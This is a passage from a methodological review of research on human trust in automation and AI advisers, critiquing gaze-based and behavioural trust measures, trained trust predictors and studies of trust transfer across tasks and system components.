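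The sizes of the correlations would be more informative. If the true correlation were −.3 in every task, most results would fall between about −.55 and 0, with many near the middle. If it were strong in some tasks and absent in others, the results would cluster around −.6 and 0. Researchers would have to calculate the same scores in several tasks to tell whether the differences came from the tasks or the scores. Low power almost certainly explains some of the non-significant results, but there is too little evidence to say how many.

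### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most of these correlations compare people with one another, so even a precise average of them may not describe the relation within each person. The two relations can differ, as they may have done in the pasteurisation plant. For a car that adapts to its driver, the relevant question is whether she looks at the road less when her own trust rises. The table shows how the two relations could differ for three invented drivers.

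| Driver | Trust, early | Trust, late | Looks per minute, early | Looks per minute, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Carla | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The correlation across drivers is zero both early and late, because Ben, whose trust is in the middle, looks around a lot. Yet every driver's trust rises by two points while the number of looks falls by two. Gaze would be useless for ranking these drivers by trust, but it would follow each driver's changes perfectly. The opposite could happen if cautious people habitually trust cars less and watch the road more, but don't change how much they watch it when their trust changes.

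Correlations across people partly reflect lasting differences in skill, habits, self-confidence and how people use rating scales (one person's 7 may be another's 5). Comparing each person with their own average removes these differences, but not the effects of things that change along with trust during a session, such as boredom.

Group averages over time can't settle the question either. In Sato and colleagues' three-session experiment, performance-based trust rose and participants looked less at the automated task. The averages could have moved this way even if half of the participants gained trust without changing where they looked and the other half looked less without gaining trust. Researchers need to check whether the people whose trust rose most also reduced their looking most. The studies in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* collected suitable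 data, because drivers rated their trust before and after each of several drives and an eye tracker recorded their gaze as they drove.

The way researchers group their data can also make a relation look much stronger. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) pooled all the participants' interactions with an AI adviser and grouped them by the trust level the person had most recently reported. The correlation between trust level and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95, depending on the task. Each data point was an average over many decisions, which removed most of the variation between individual decisions, so this result need not contradict Patton's .15.

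To see how large this effect can be, suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 40% among people who rate their trust at 0 to 60% among those who rate it at 10. If all eleven ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about .13. But with 200 decisions at each rating, the correlation between the rating and the average switch rate is typically close to .9. The higher figure is useful for predicting how a large group will act on average, but it greatly overstates how well someone could infer one person's trust from one decision.

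### Whether the questionnaires are at fault

A defender of behavioural measures can reply that a weak correlation with questionnaires may partly reflect faults in the questionnaires. If people answer inconsistently, even a perfect behavioural measure will correlate poorly with their answers. The usual correction for this is:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of the questionnaire × consistency of the behavioural measure)

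A measure's consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how closely its scores agree when the measurement is repeated. If consistency is .8 for the questionnaire and .7 for the behaviour, an observed correlation of .15 implies a true one of about .20. The true correlation would be .5 only if both consistencies were around .3, which would make either measure nearly useless. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to hide a strong relation.

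A more serious possibility is that the questionnaires measure the wrong thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two trust scales, one of them by Chancey and colleagues, measure different constructs (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*). A behaviour could then correlate strongly with one kind of trust and only weakly with the other. A questionnaire can also be too general. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study, for example, gave one set of ratings for automation that handled four different tasks.

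Some evidence also supports the questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes work by McGrath and colleagues, who tested the twelve-item Jian checklist and a three-item version of it on modern AI systems. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But these intentions were also self-reported, so this doesn't show that the scale predicts what people do.

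Raees and Papangelis argue that even a good measure of trust would not show whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Trust is a broad impression of a system, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each piece of advice.

Experiments that change the automation's reliability are a fairer test of the questionnaires, because the researchers know what changed and in which direction. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings responded more than reliance did, the opposite of what one would expect from insensitive questionnaires. Holland and colleagues' results suggest the reverse. If the questionnaires are badly flawed, the evidence for gaze as a measure of trust is weaker too, because researchers have mostly judged gaze by how well it agrees with the questionnaires.

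## Gaze and trained predictors when people judge AI advice

In the driving studies, people who trusted the car more tended to look at the road less. A driver can rely on a self-driving car while watching a video, but people can't follow on-screen advice without reading it. Someone who copies an AI adviser's answer has to look at its panel while copying it, whereas someone who ignores the adviser may never look there.

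A long look at advice is hard to interpret because the person may be using the advice, comparing it with the evidence, or puzzling over why it differs from what she expected. The length of the look also depends on the form of the advice. A coloured diagram takes many more glances to read than the single word "true", even for someone who accepts it completely.

The closest counterpart to watching the road is looking at the evidence behind the advice, such as the X-ray image that an AI has labelled. If the driving rule holds anywhere in these tasks, it should hold here, so people who trust the AI more should look at the evidence less. Two researchers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same person if one counted looks at the advice and the other counted looks at the evidence.

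### Trust and gaze in a cube puzzle

In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) expected people to look longer at advice they trusted. They based this on earlier findings that people look longer at the option they end up choosing, and that looking at something makes people like it more.

Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and had to colour in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. An AI's suggested grid appeared once they had filled in four squares. One group's suggestions were always right, another group's had one wrong square in four of the ten puzzles, and the third group's were wrong in about half of the squares. After each puzzle, participants rated their trust in the suggestion and their reliance on it. The analysis covered 347 puzzles from 35 people.

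| Quality of the suggestions | Reported trust (out of 7) | Reported reliance (out of 7) | Squares matching the suggestion | Looking time on the suggestion, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6.19 | 4.68 | 98% | 13%, 18% |
| A few small errors | 4.29 | 3.58 | 90% | 12%, 18% |
| Large errors every time | 2.30 | 2.53 | 55% | 12%, 14% |

"Early" and "late" are the first and second halves of the time after the suggestion appeared. Trust differed by almost four points between the best and worst AI, but looking time did not differ significantly (p = .49). The correlation between looking time and reported trust was .04 for views from below and .07 for views from above. A study of 35 people could miss a moderate correlation, but such a large difference in trust should have made one easier to find.

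Looking time was more closely related to the other measures. Its correlation with reported reliance was .37 for views from below and .30 for views from above, and its correlation with agreement was .19 for both. A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variance, although Cao and Huang call these relations strong. They also calculated their p-values as if every puzzle were a separate observation, although each person did about five of each kind. If each person counts as one data point, the 95% interval around .19 runs from −.15 to .49.

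Participants' descriptions of their strategies help to explain why trust and gaze were unrelated. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 wrote that they solved the puzzle themselves and then compared answers, so many of their looks at the AI's answer were to check it against their own. Some people with an inaccurate AI used its suggestion to see which way round the structure should go but chose the colours themselves, so they had a reason to study the suggestion closely even though they trusted little of it.

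Task difficulty affected how much people looked at the AI's suggestion more than the AI's quality did. People spent 17% of their looking time on the suggestion when they had to imagine the view from below, and 13% when they had to imagine the easier view from above (p < .001). Their reported trust did not differ significantly between the two views.

### Three measures of reliance in the same experiment

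In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) used the same data to compare three measures of reliance: agreement with the suggestion, the share of looking time spent on it, and reported reliance. They calculated how much each person's score varied from puzzle to puzzle and examined whether that variation depended on the AI's quality.

The three measures showed different patterns of variation across the groups. Agreement varied least with the perfect AI (average standard deviation .05, compared with .14 and .18 for the other two). Gaze varied about equally in all three groups (p = .96). Reported reliance varied more with the slightly flawed AI than with the bad one (1.92 points against 1.13). Cao and colleagues suggest that people always looked at the suggestion, whether or not they meant to use it. They add that someone might look at it out of distrust and then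 choose a different answer.

Here, too, people can agree with the AI without relying on it. Someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle correctly would match its suggestions on 100%, 97.5% and about 49% of squares in the three groups. Actual agreement was similar, at 98%, 90% and 55%, so most of the difference between groups could have arisen without any reliance.

When people practised without the AI, they got 99% of squares right for views from above, so their 98% agreement with the perfect AI on these views could reflect no reliance at all. Views from below were harder, and people got only 49% of squares right in practice. An untouched grid would have scored about the same, because one coloured square was given and seven squares were meant to stay blank. With the perfect AI, people got 98% right on these views too, so here the same agreement score probably reflects heavy reliance.

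### Looking at the evidence instead

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' gaze on both the advice and the evidence. Each of the 54 participants judged whether 12 claims were true or false after reading a supporting passage. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice.

People looked at the passage less when they got correct advice than when they got none. They looked at it more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct, probably because incorrect advice conflicted with the passage. A person's general trust in the AI could stay the same while how much they looked at the passage varied with the quality of each piece of advice. The participants did not rate their trust after each claim, so the experiment can't show whether those who trusted the AI more looked at the passage less.

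Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, built a model around this kind of checking. Their participants monitored drones with an AI that suggested alarms, and had to balance deciding quickly against taking time to verify each alarm. The study found that gaze patterns related to verification could distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance. Appropriate reliance here means balancing speed and checking well, not just making the right decision about each alarm.

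Suppose two operators accept the same correct alarm, one after inspecting the drone and the other without looking. Both made the right decision, but the second would probably have accepted a false alarm too. Gaze data can reveal this risk before anything goes wrong, so a designer could use it to warn people when they are checking too little. It doesn't necessarily reveal trust, because an operator may also skip a check because she has run out of time.

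### How researchers train and test a predictor

The drone model is a trained predictor. To build one for trust, researchers record many trials and collect a trust rating for each. They describe each trial by a set of features, such as how often the person looked at each area and how wide her pupils were. They then use an algorithm to fit a rule that links the features to the ratings, and test the rule on trials they held back.

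Researchers often divide the ratings into "high" and "low" and report the share that the predictor gets right. This accuracy means little without the base rate. If 80% of the ratings are high, a rule that always predicts "high" is 80% accurate without using gaze. The area under the curve (AUC) helps to expose such rules. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen high case than to a randomly chosen low one, so .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

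The choice of which trials to hold back determines what kind of generalisation the test measures.

| Split | Trials held back | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| By trial | Some trials from every person | Whether the rule works on new trials from people it has already met |
| By person | Every trial from some people | Whether it works on strangers |
| By condition | Every trial of one kind, such as those with wrong advice | Whether it survives a change within the task |
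| By task | Every trial from a different task | Whether it works outside the task it came from |

Splitting the data by trial can make a useless gaze measure look good. Suppose 40 people each do 12 trials. Half of them give high trust ratings on 80% of their trials, and the other half on only 20%. Pupil size differs from person to person but is unrelated to trust. If the researchers split by trial, the algorithm can learn to link Anna's pupil size with the high ratings she usually gives, and predict "high" for her remaining trials. Doing this for everyone gives an accuracy of 80%. If the researchers hold back all of Anna's trials, the algorithm isn't trained on any of her ratings, so her pupil size doesn't help predict them. Over many people held back this way, accuracy falls to 50%.

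Sun, Wei and colleagues warn about the same problem, and add that reading speed and fixation habits are also stable enough to identify a person. A split by trial is still reasonable for a product that will be fitted to each user's data, such as a car that collects trust ratings from its owner during the first week. But the predictor should have to outperform a rule that ignores gaze and gives each person's usual answer, which would be right 80% of the time in this example.

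The failure in a split by condition can be easier to repair. Suppose that, when advice is correct, trusting people spend 40% of their time looking at the evidence and doubtful people spend 60%. The predictor learns to label anyone above 50% doubtful. When the advice is wrong, the figures rise to 55% and 75%. The predictor now labels everyone doubtful, and if the two groups are equally large, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. It still ranks every doubtful person above every trusting person, so its AUC is still 1. A few trust ratings from the new condition would be enough to correct the cut-off.

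Even a split by person can leave the same texts in the training and test data. If everyone reads the same 12 texts, a predictor might learn to identify a long text from the number of fixations and output the rating that other people usually gave it. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep some texts, as well as some people, out of the training data and test the predictor on those.

### Predicting agreement halfway through the puzzle

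Cao and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict how closely a person's final grid would match the AI's suggestion. The models used shifts of gaze between the suggestion, the picture and the person's own grid, along with the time taken, the difficulty of the puzzle and the person's familiarity with AI. From halfway through the puzzle, they also used how well the unfinished grid matched the suggestion. The researchers tested the models on 70 new puzzles from people in the training data and 90 puzzles from nine new people.

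For the new people, the mean squared error was .061 at the start of a puzzle, .049 after 40% of the time and .031 after half. The square roots give typical errors of about 25, 22 and 18 percentage points of agreement. At the start, the model was no better than always guessing the overall average, although Cao and colleagues were surprised that its error was fairly low even then. The averages and spreads for the three AI groups imply that always guessing the average would have given an error of about .058. By halfway, the model's error was nearly 50% lower than that.

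More than half of the improvement came between the 40% and 50% marks, when the model began to use the match between the unfinished grid and the suggestion. This match is not a gaze measure, and it may have little to do with reliance. If the suggestion is mostly wrong and the person is solving the puzzle correctly, her unfinished grid already conflicts with the suggestion, and her final grid will too.

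Another set of models predicted the share of looking time on the suggestion. Their error for new people at the halfway point was .0029, a tenth of the error for agreement, but much of that difference is because looking time varied over a narrower range. The typical error was about 5 percentage points, and the share itself was usually below 20%. The prediction is also partly circular, because people whose eyes move to the suggestion more often will usually spend more time on it.

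Reported reliance was much harder to predict. No feature passed even a lenient statistical threshold (p < .25). With the ratings grouped into three categories, the final accuracy for new people was 65% in the paper's table but 72% in its text.

The models of agreement were about as accurate on new people as on new puzzles from people in the training data (errors of .031 and .036 at the halfway point), so they probably did not depend on patterns specific to individuals. This evidence is tentative because there were only nine people, and their results would depend heavily on which AI they had. The researchers also seem to have chosen the features using all the trials, including the test trials, which would make the errors look somewhat too small.

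### Predicting trust in health information

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict reported trust. In their laboratory study, 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and the others by a language model. Labels attributed half of the answers to professionals and half to AI, regardless of their actual source. After each answer, participants filled in a trust questionnaire.

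People trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62 out of 5). But they trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI (3.80 against 3.67). People who fixated longer on the label tended to report more trust, which is the opposite of the pattern in driving. Those who looked at the rating scale more often tended to report less trust. Heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature had no significant correlation with trust.

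Sun, Ma and colleagues tested their predictors on each person in turn, after training them on everyone else. They divided the ratings at the median, so guessing should be right about half of the time. The best of ten algorithms reached 73% accuracy using gaze alone. Picking the best of ten usually overstates accuracy, but seven of them scored between 67% and 73%, so about 70% is a fair estimate. When the researchers predicted the exact trust score instead, gaze explained 25% of the variance, and adding the bodily signals raised this to 35%. Explaining 25% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of .5 between predicted and actual scores, well above what most single gaze measures have achieved.

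This is encouraging for using gaze to measure new people's trust, but the set-up may have made prediction easier than it would be in real use. The researchers calculated gaze features for the label, the text and the rating scale. If the predictors used all three, they relied partly on how people behaved while filling in the trust questionnaire. A fairer test would exclude gaze at the rating scale. The predictors may also have identified particular texts, since people rated the language model's answers higher and looked at them for longer.

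### Predicting mental load and confidence

Sun, Wei and colleagues used predictors to estimate how much mental effort people reported, how confident they were in their decision and whether that decision was correct. They did not predict trust, but their study is relevant to it because it examined whether gaze predictors work equally well when the advice changes. It too held back one person's data at a time for testing.

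The algorithms were most accurate at predicting whether people had judged a claim correctly. Most reached about 79% using gaze, which the paper presents as evidence that gaze carries robust information about correctness. But participants were right on 78% of claims without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, so predicting that every judgment was correct would have been about as accurate. The AUCs for gaze alone across all the claims were between .49 and .62. Accuracy was highest for claims with incorrect advice, where participants were also right most often.

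The results for mental load were a little better. One algorithm reached 62% accuracy with an AUC of .51, almost exactly what it would have scored by predicting high load on every trial. The best gaze-only algorithms reached 66%, with an AUC of up to .69. Predictions from background questions about age, education, experience with AI and tendency to trust technology were just as accurate, at up to 68%. Combining gaze data with these answers raised accuracy to 73%. For confidence, the best gaze-only result across all conditions was 67%, compared with about 65% from always predicting "high".

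The confidence predictors shared a weakness with the health study. Gaze at the panel where people rated their confidence provided some of the most informative features, but an ordinary AI system wouldn't have such a panel.

Sun, Wei and colleagues also trained separate predictors for claims with no advice, correct advice and incorrect advice. One algorithm predicted confidence with 67%, 71% and 67% accuracy in these conditions, and load with 64%, 58% and 60%. The most informative features also differed between conditions. Looks at the advice were important for predicting whether people's decisions were right when the advice was correct, but looks at the passage ranked higher when it was incorrect. They conclude that the link between gaze and mental state depends on the advice.

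That conclusion is plausible, but the differences in accuracy are weak evidence for it. Each separate predictor had at most 216 trials, four from each person, and the base rates differed between conditions, so accuracy would vary somewhat even if the link stayed the same. The researchers did not test the conclusion directly, which would mean training a predictor on claims with correct advice and trying it on claims with incorrect advice.

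Sending each trial to the predictor for its own condition did not clearly improve on using a single predictor for all conditions. It would also be hard to do in practice, because it requires knowing whether the advice is correct, and a system with that information could withhold the wrong advice instead.

### The missing test on a new task

| Predictor | What it predicts | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
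| Cao and colleagues | Agreement with the AI | New puzzles from known people, and new people | Typical error of 18 to 19 percentage points at halfway |
| Wu and colleagues | Over-reliance and under-reliance | A second user study | Reliable detection during the task, according to the researchers |
| Sun, Ma and colleagues | Reported trust, high or low | New people | 73% accuracy from gaze |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | Mental load and confidence | New people | 66% and 67% accuracy from gaze |

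None of these four teams reports training a predictor on one task and testing it on another. Cao and colleagues expect the weights in their models to change in a new task, but think the same features might still be useful. That may be optimistic for predicting trust. Long looks at the road were associated with less trust among drivers, long looks at a source label with more trust among readers, and long looks at a suggested grid with neither. A predictor trained on the drivers would tend to rank the readers' trust in the wrong order, and changing its cut-off wouldn't correct the ranking.

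A predictor trained on one task would be most likely to work on another if it used a feature that serves a similar purpose in both, such as the share of time people spend looking at the raw information the system processes. Researchers could then check separately whether the predictor still ranks people correctly and whether its old cut-off still works.

To test whether a predictor generalises across tasks, researchers would also need different people in the second task. If the same person did both, the predictor could identify her from her pupil data and predict her trust in the second system from her trust in the first. The prediction would be right if her trust carried over, even if gaze and trust were unrelated in the second task. The researchers would then mistake trust transfer for evidence that the measure generalises.

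## Experiments that follow the same people across tasks

When the same people do several tasks, researchers can test whether trust in one task affects trust in the next, whether reliance in one task affects reliance in the next, and whether reliance is related to trust in the same way in each task. Only the third test shows whether reliance measures trust in more than one task, and most experiments have not included it.

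### Beliefs and delegation in three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task: finding grammatical errors in sentences, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants, and each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer. They could earn a bonus for doing well. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

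Before each task and after each trial, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next answer right. This is a belief about accuracy, which is only part of trust, but it is easy to compare across tasks. Biswas and colleagues modelled the first estimate in a new task roughly like this:

first estimate = 0.3 × last estimate in the previous task + adjustments for the task, its position in the order and the person

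The model that adjusted for the person gave a coefficient of 0.3, so someone who ended one task with an estimate of 80% would start the next about 12 points higher than someone who had ended at 40%. A simpler model without that adjustment gave a coefficient of 0.43.

The coefficient alone doesn't prove that trust transferred, because an optimist could give high estimates in every task even if the first had no effect on the second. Better evidence is that the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' first estimate in the next, in a statistical model that left out their own earlier estimates. The researchers assigned the task order at random, so this is unlikely to be because optimists happened to start with the tasks where the AI was more accurate.

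Biswas and colleagues also compared how beliefs changed within a task with what Bayes' rule prescribes:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. The number n measures how firmly the person held her first estimate, as if she had already seen n answers. To find n, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. If n is 9 and the first estimate is 60%, one right answer should raise the estimate by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the rule.

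Slow learning makes the effect of an earlier task last longer. Suppose two people start a task 12 points apart, both with an n of 9, and see the same ten answers. Under Bayes' rule they would end about 6 points apart, but if they learned half as fast, they would end about 9 points apart. A researcher who compares reliance in two tasks therefore has to vary the order of the tasks, or experience in the first will affect the result for the second.

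People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a model with both predictors, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. For someone who would otherwise delegate half of the time, a 20-point rise in belief increases delegation to about 59%, while the same rise in self-confidence reduces it to about 42%. If people simply weigh trust against self-confidence, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and the estimates are close enough to be consistent with this.

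Belief and delegation were positively related in all three tasks, most strongly for grammar and most weakly for pictures. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people already delegated so many picture questions that belief could make little difference. However, the AI was always 90% accurate on pictures and 30% accurate on grammar, so the difference could come from its accuracy instead of the kind of task. The researchers could have separated the two by varying which task had which accuracy, while still showing everyone all three levels. The experiment supports treating more delegation within a task as a sign of more trust, but not treating equal delegation rates in different tasks as a sign of equal trust.

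### Trust and intended delegation

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) tested only the relation between trust and delegation, within one kind of task. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos. After seeing an answer presented as coming from an AI, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check its output, or delegate fully.

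When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% interval 7 to 31). This would raise a 10% chance of choosing full delegation to about 62%. The comparison is within each person, so lasting differences between people can't explain the result.

But participants only stated whether they intended to delegate. Their answer did not affect the next trial, and they lost nothing if the AI was wrong. Both measures were ratings, and participants reported their trust just before their intention, so those who reported high trust may have chosen delegation partly to be consistent. The result is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than it appears from the odds.

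High trust usually didn't lead to full delegation. Participants gave one of the two highest trust ratings in 217 of the 392 trials, but in 172 of these they chose to check the AI's output or reject its help. At the very highest rating, they chose full delegation in 27 of 64 trials. A researcher who read every intention to check as distrust would have misjudged most of the trusting participants. Intended delegation also rose from one video to the next, after allowing for trust, which showed no such trend. Participants may have become more comfortable with the AI or grown tired.

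### When trust spreads to another task

Biswas and colleagues showed that experience in one task can affect trust in another, but not between which tasks trust is most likely to transfer. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) examined this with 32 people in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. Each person took part in one experiment with a household robot, which fetched objects or moved around a room, and another with a simulated self-driving car, which parked or dealt with junctions and other traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated their trust that the robot or car could do three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the three again.

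After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points out of 7 from their trust in other tasks of the same type, and by 1.78 points from their trust in tasks of the other type. The demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks of the same type. After the car succeeded at a task, trust in that task differed by 1.25 points from trust in easier tasks and by 2.43 points from trust in harder ones. This is reasonable, since a car that can park between other cars can probably park in an empty lot, but the reverse doesn't follow.

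Soh and colleagues also concluded that some trust transfers between different types of task, because the average change there was significantly above zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they ignored the direction of each change. A rise of one point and a fall of one point both counted as 1, so small random shifts in people's ratings between the two occasions would put the average above zero even without any transfer.

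Their mathematical model treats trust as a function that gives a separate value for each task. It places tasks in an imaginary space, where similar tasks are close together, and defines similarity as:

similarity = exp(−distance²)

In the simplest case, when someone first watches the robot succeed at a task, the model raises its estimate of how capable they think the robot is at that task. It also raises the estimate for every other task in proportion to its similarity to the first. If the estimate for the demonstrated task rises by 1 unit, the estimate for a task at a distance of 0.3 from it rises by about 0.91 units, but the estimate for one at 1.5 rises by only 0.11. The model then converts the estimates into trust on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also start harder tasks at a lower level.

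This model was one of three. Another was based on a neural network, and the third combined the two. All three predicted trust for new tasks and new people better than earlier models that treat trust as a single number. But they predict reported trust from what people have seen the robot do, without using reliance or gaze. Their success therefore shows that trust transfer is partly predictable, but it doesn't show that a behavioural measure generalises.

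The experiment did not measure reliance either. Soh and colleagues report that later work, which measured behaviour such as taking over from the robot, also found evidence of transfer. As part of that work, *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) examines how people use their impressions of a robot's capability and intentions when deciding whether to delegate.

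Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, ran three experiments and found no systematic transfer, because people's judgments of what the robots could do varied so much. Soh and colleagues let participants sort the tasks themselves, which may have produced a more orderly pattern by matching the test to each person's idea of similarity. Law and colleagues also changed the robot's environment, which could have given people more to disagree about.

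### Five tasks with one AI agent

Average trust can differ between tasks even if each person carries some trust from one task to the next. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

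| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people trust an agent differently for each task, but trust was nearly the same in every task except the email, where it was lower. They suggest that trust fell for the email because other people would see it and the agent couldn't take it back. The submission check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the final step to the student. This explanation is plausible, though students also thought the agent did the email task least well, which could have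 lowered their trust.

The students' wish for the agent to ask for approval changed much more than their trust. In the email task, this wish was about 2.1 points higher than the average of the other tasks, while trust was about 0.8 points lower. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited, in case they wanted to add or remove something. Requests for approval could therefore be a misleading measure of trust across these tasks, because people also want a last chance to change their minds. The study can't test this directly, because the students had to use the agent for every task and only rated their wish for approval.

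### When one component is faulty

Trust can also spread between parts of the same system. When people have *system-wide trust*, they treat several automated aids as one unit, so a fault in one lowers trust in the others, whereas with *component-specific trust* they judge each aid separately.

In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), Keller and Rice tested whether people trust a set of aids as a whole or judge each aid separately. Participants flew a simulated drone and monitored two gauges, each with an aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

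Later experiments used more than two gauges, because with only two, the faulty aid was half of the system. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), participants monitored four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but how often participants agreed with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

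*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges with eight aids, one 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. False alarms and misses by the faulty aid both affected how people responded to the perfect ones. False alarms had the larger effect, on both compliance and reliance in the narrow sense. A companion article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) found the same. The eight aids were right 96.25% of the time on average, so people who treated every aid as having that average reliability should have lost little trust in the perfect ones.

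The conclusions about trust in the gauge experiments rest mostly on behaviour, which could spread from one gauge to another for reasons other than trust. Suppose a participant thinks a gauge is 95% reliable, and loses 5 points for missing a failure and 0.5 points for each look. She shouldn't check it, because looking is worthwhile only if reliability is below 90%. But if she is already checking the faulty gauge next to it, she might lose only 0.1 points by looking at the good one too. Looking is then worthwhile below 98%, so she should check both gauges, even though she trusts the good one as much as before.

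A fault in one device can also lower people's ratings of trust in others. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the plane's other automation too, such as its autopilot and landing gear. The result was similar when 120 people imagined a rental car, with or without a faulty fuel warning light. These surveys measured only reported trust, and participants had no experience with any of the devices. Rice and colleagues caution that people may not act as they say they would.

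### A smart home where trust did not fall

Not every experiment has found that trust spreads across a whole system. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, trust in one automated controller could change without affecting trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) measured trust and use in a simulated smart home, where 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms by hand or asked a voice assistant to do it. The assistant was perfectly reliable in the first block, but in the second its reliability in the living room fell to 60%. Half of the students heard one voice for all the rooms, and the others heard a different voice for each.

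| Group | Measure | Living room, before and after | Average of other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Trust (out of 100) | 47, 21 | 46, 65 |
| One voice | Use | 35%, 28% | 34%, 51% |
| Four voices | Trust (out of 100) | 45, 24 | 45, 42 |
| Four voices | Use | 35%, 22% | 36%, 35% |

The fault had no significant effect on trust in the other rooms when there were four voices, but trust in those rooms rose when there was one. Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust because the fault seemed to affect the whole system, although in the gauge studies trust fell. The reliable rooms may have seemed better in comparison with the faulty one. Students may also have learned during the second block that those rooms worked well, which can't be ruled out because there was no group for whom every room stayed reliable.

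In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, the number of voices may have affected use as well as trust. On average, trust in the reliable rooms rose by about 19 points and use by about 17 percentage points with one voice, while both fell slightly with four. Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of voices affected only trust, because their test for use was not significant (p = .295). But that test compared the whole pattern across all four rooms, including the faulty one, and did not test this difference specifically. A larger experiment might find that use followed trust.

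It is unclear why trust falls for every component in some experiments but not in others. Similarity alone does not explain it, because from Soh and colleagues' findings one would expect trust to spread between neighbouring gauges and also between the lights in neighbouring rooms, but much less between oxygen masks and an autopilot. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may have to accept or reject a system as a whole, while people with plenty of time can judge each part. Their students worked at their own pace and lost nothing by making mistakes. Lopez and colleagues also point out that three of the few studies to find component-specific trust ran over several days, so people may learn to separate the parts with practice.

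### Whether people keep their rank

A designer might also want to know whether the people who rely most on automation in one task do so in another. If so, a short test could identify people likely to rely on automation too much.

How people rank in trust seems to be partly stable across tasks. Before starting, Biswas and colleagues' participants rated their general tendency to trust automation on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a first estimate of the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher. In Soh and colleagues' experiment, scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at .93 to .94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as the demonstrations, but at only .5 to .6 with trust in tasks of a different type. With 32 people, even the lower correlations are probably real, but they are weak enough that people's rankings could differ considerably between tasks.

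Intended delegation was also stable within a single session. In Chiatti and colleagues' model, consistent differences between participants accounted for about 85% of the variation that trust and the experimental conditions did not explain. But participants did the same kind of task seven times in a row, so this doesn't show that their ranking would be the same in a different task, or even on a different day.

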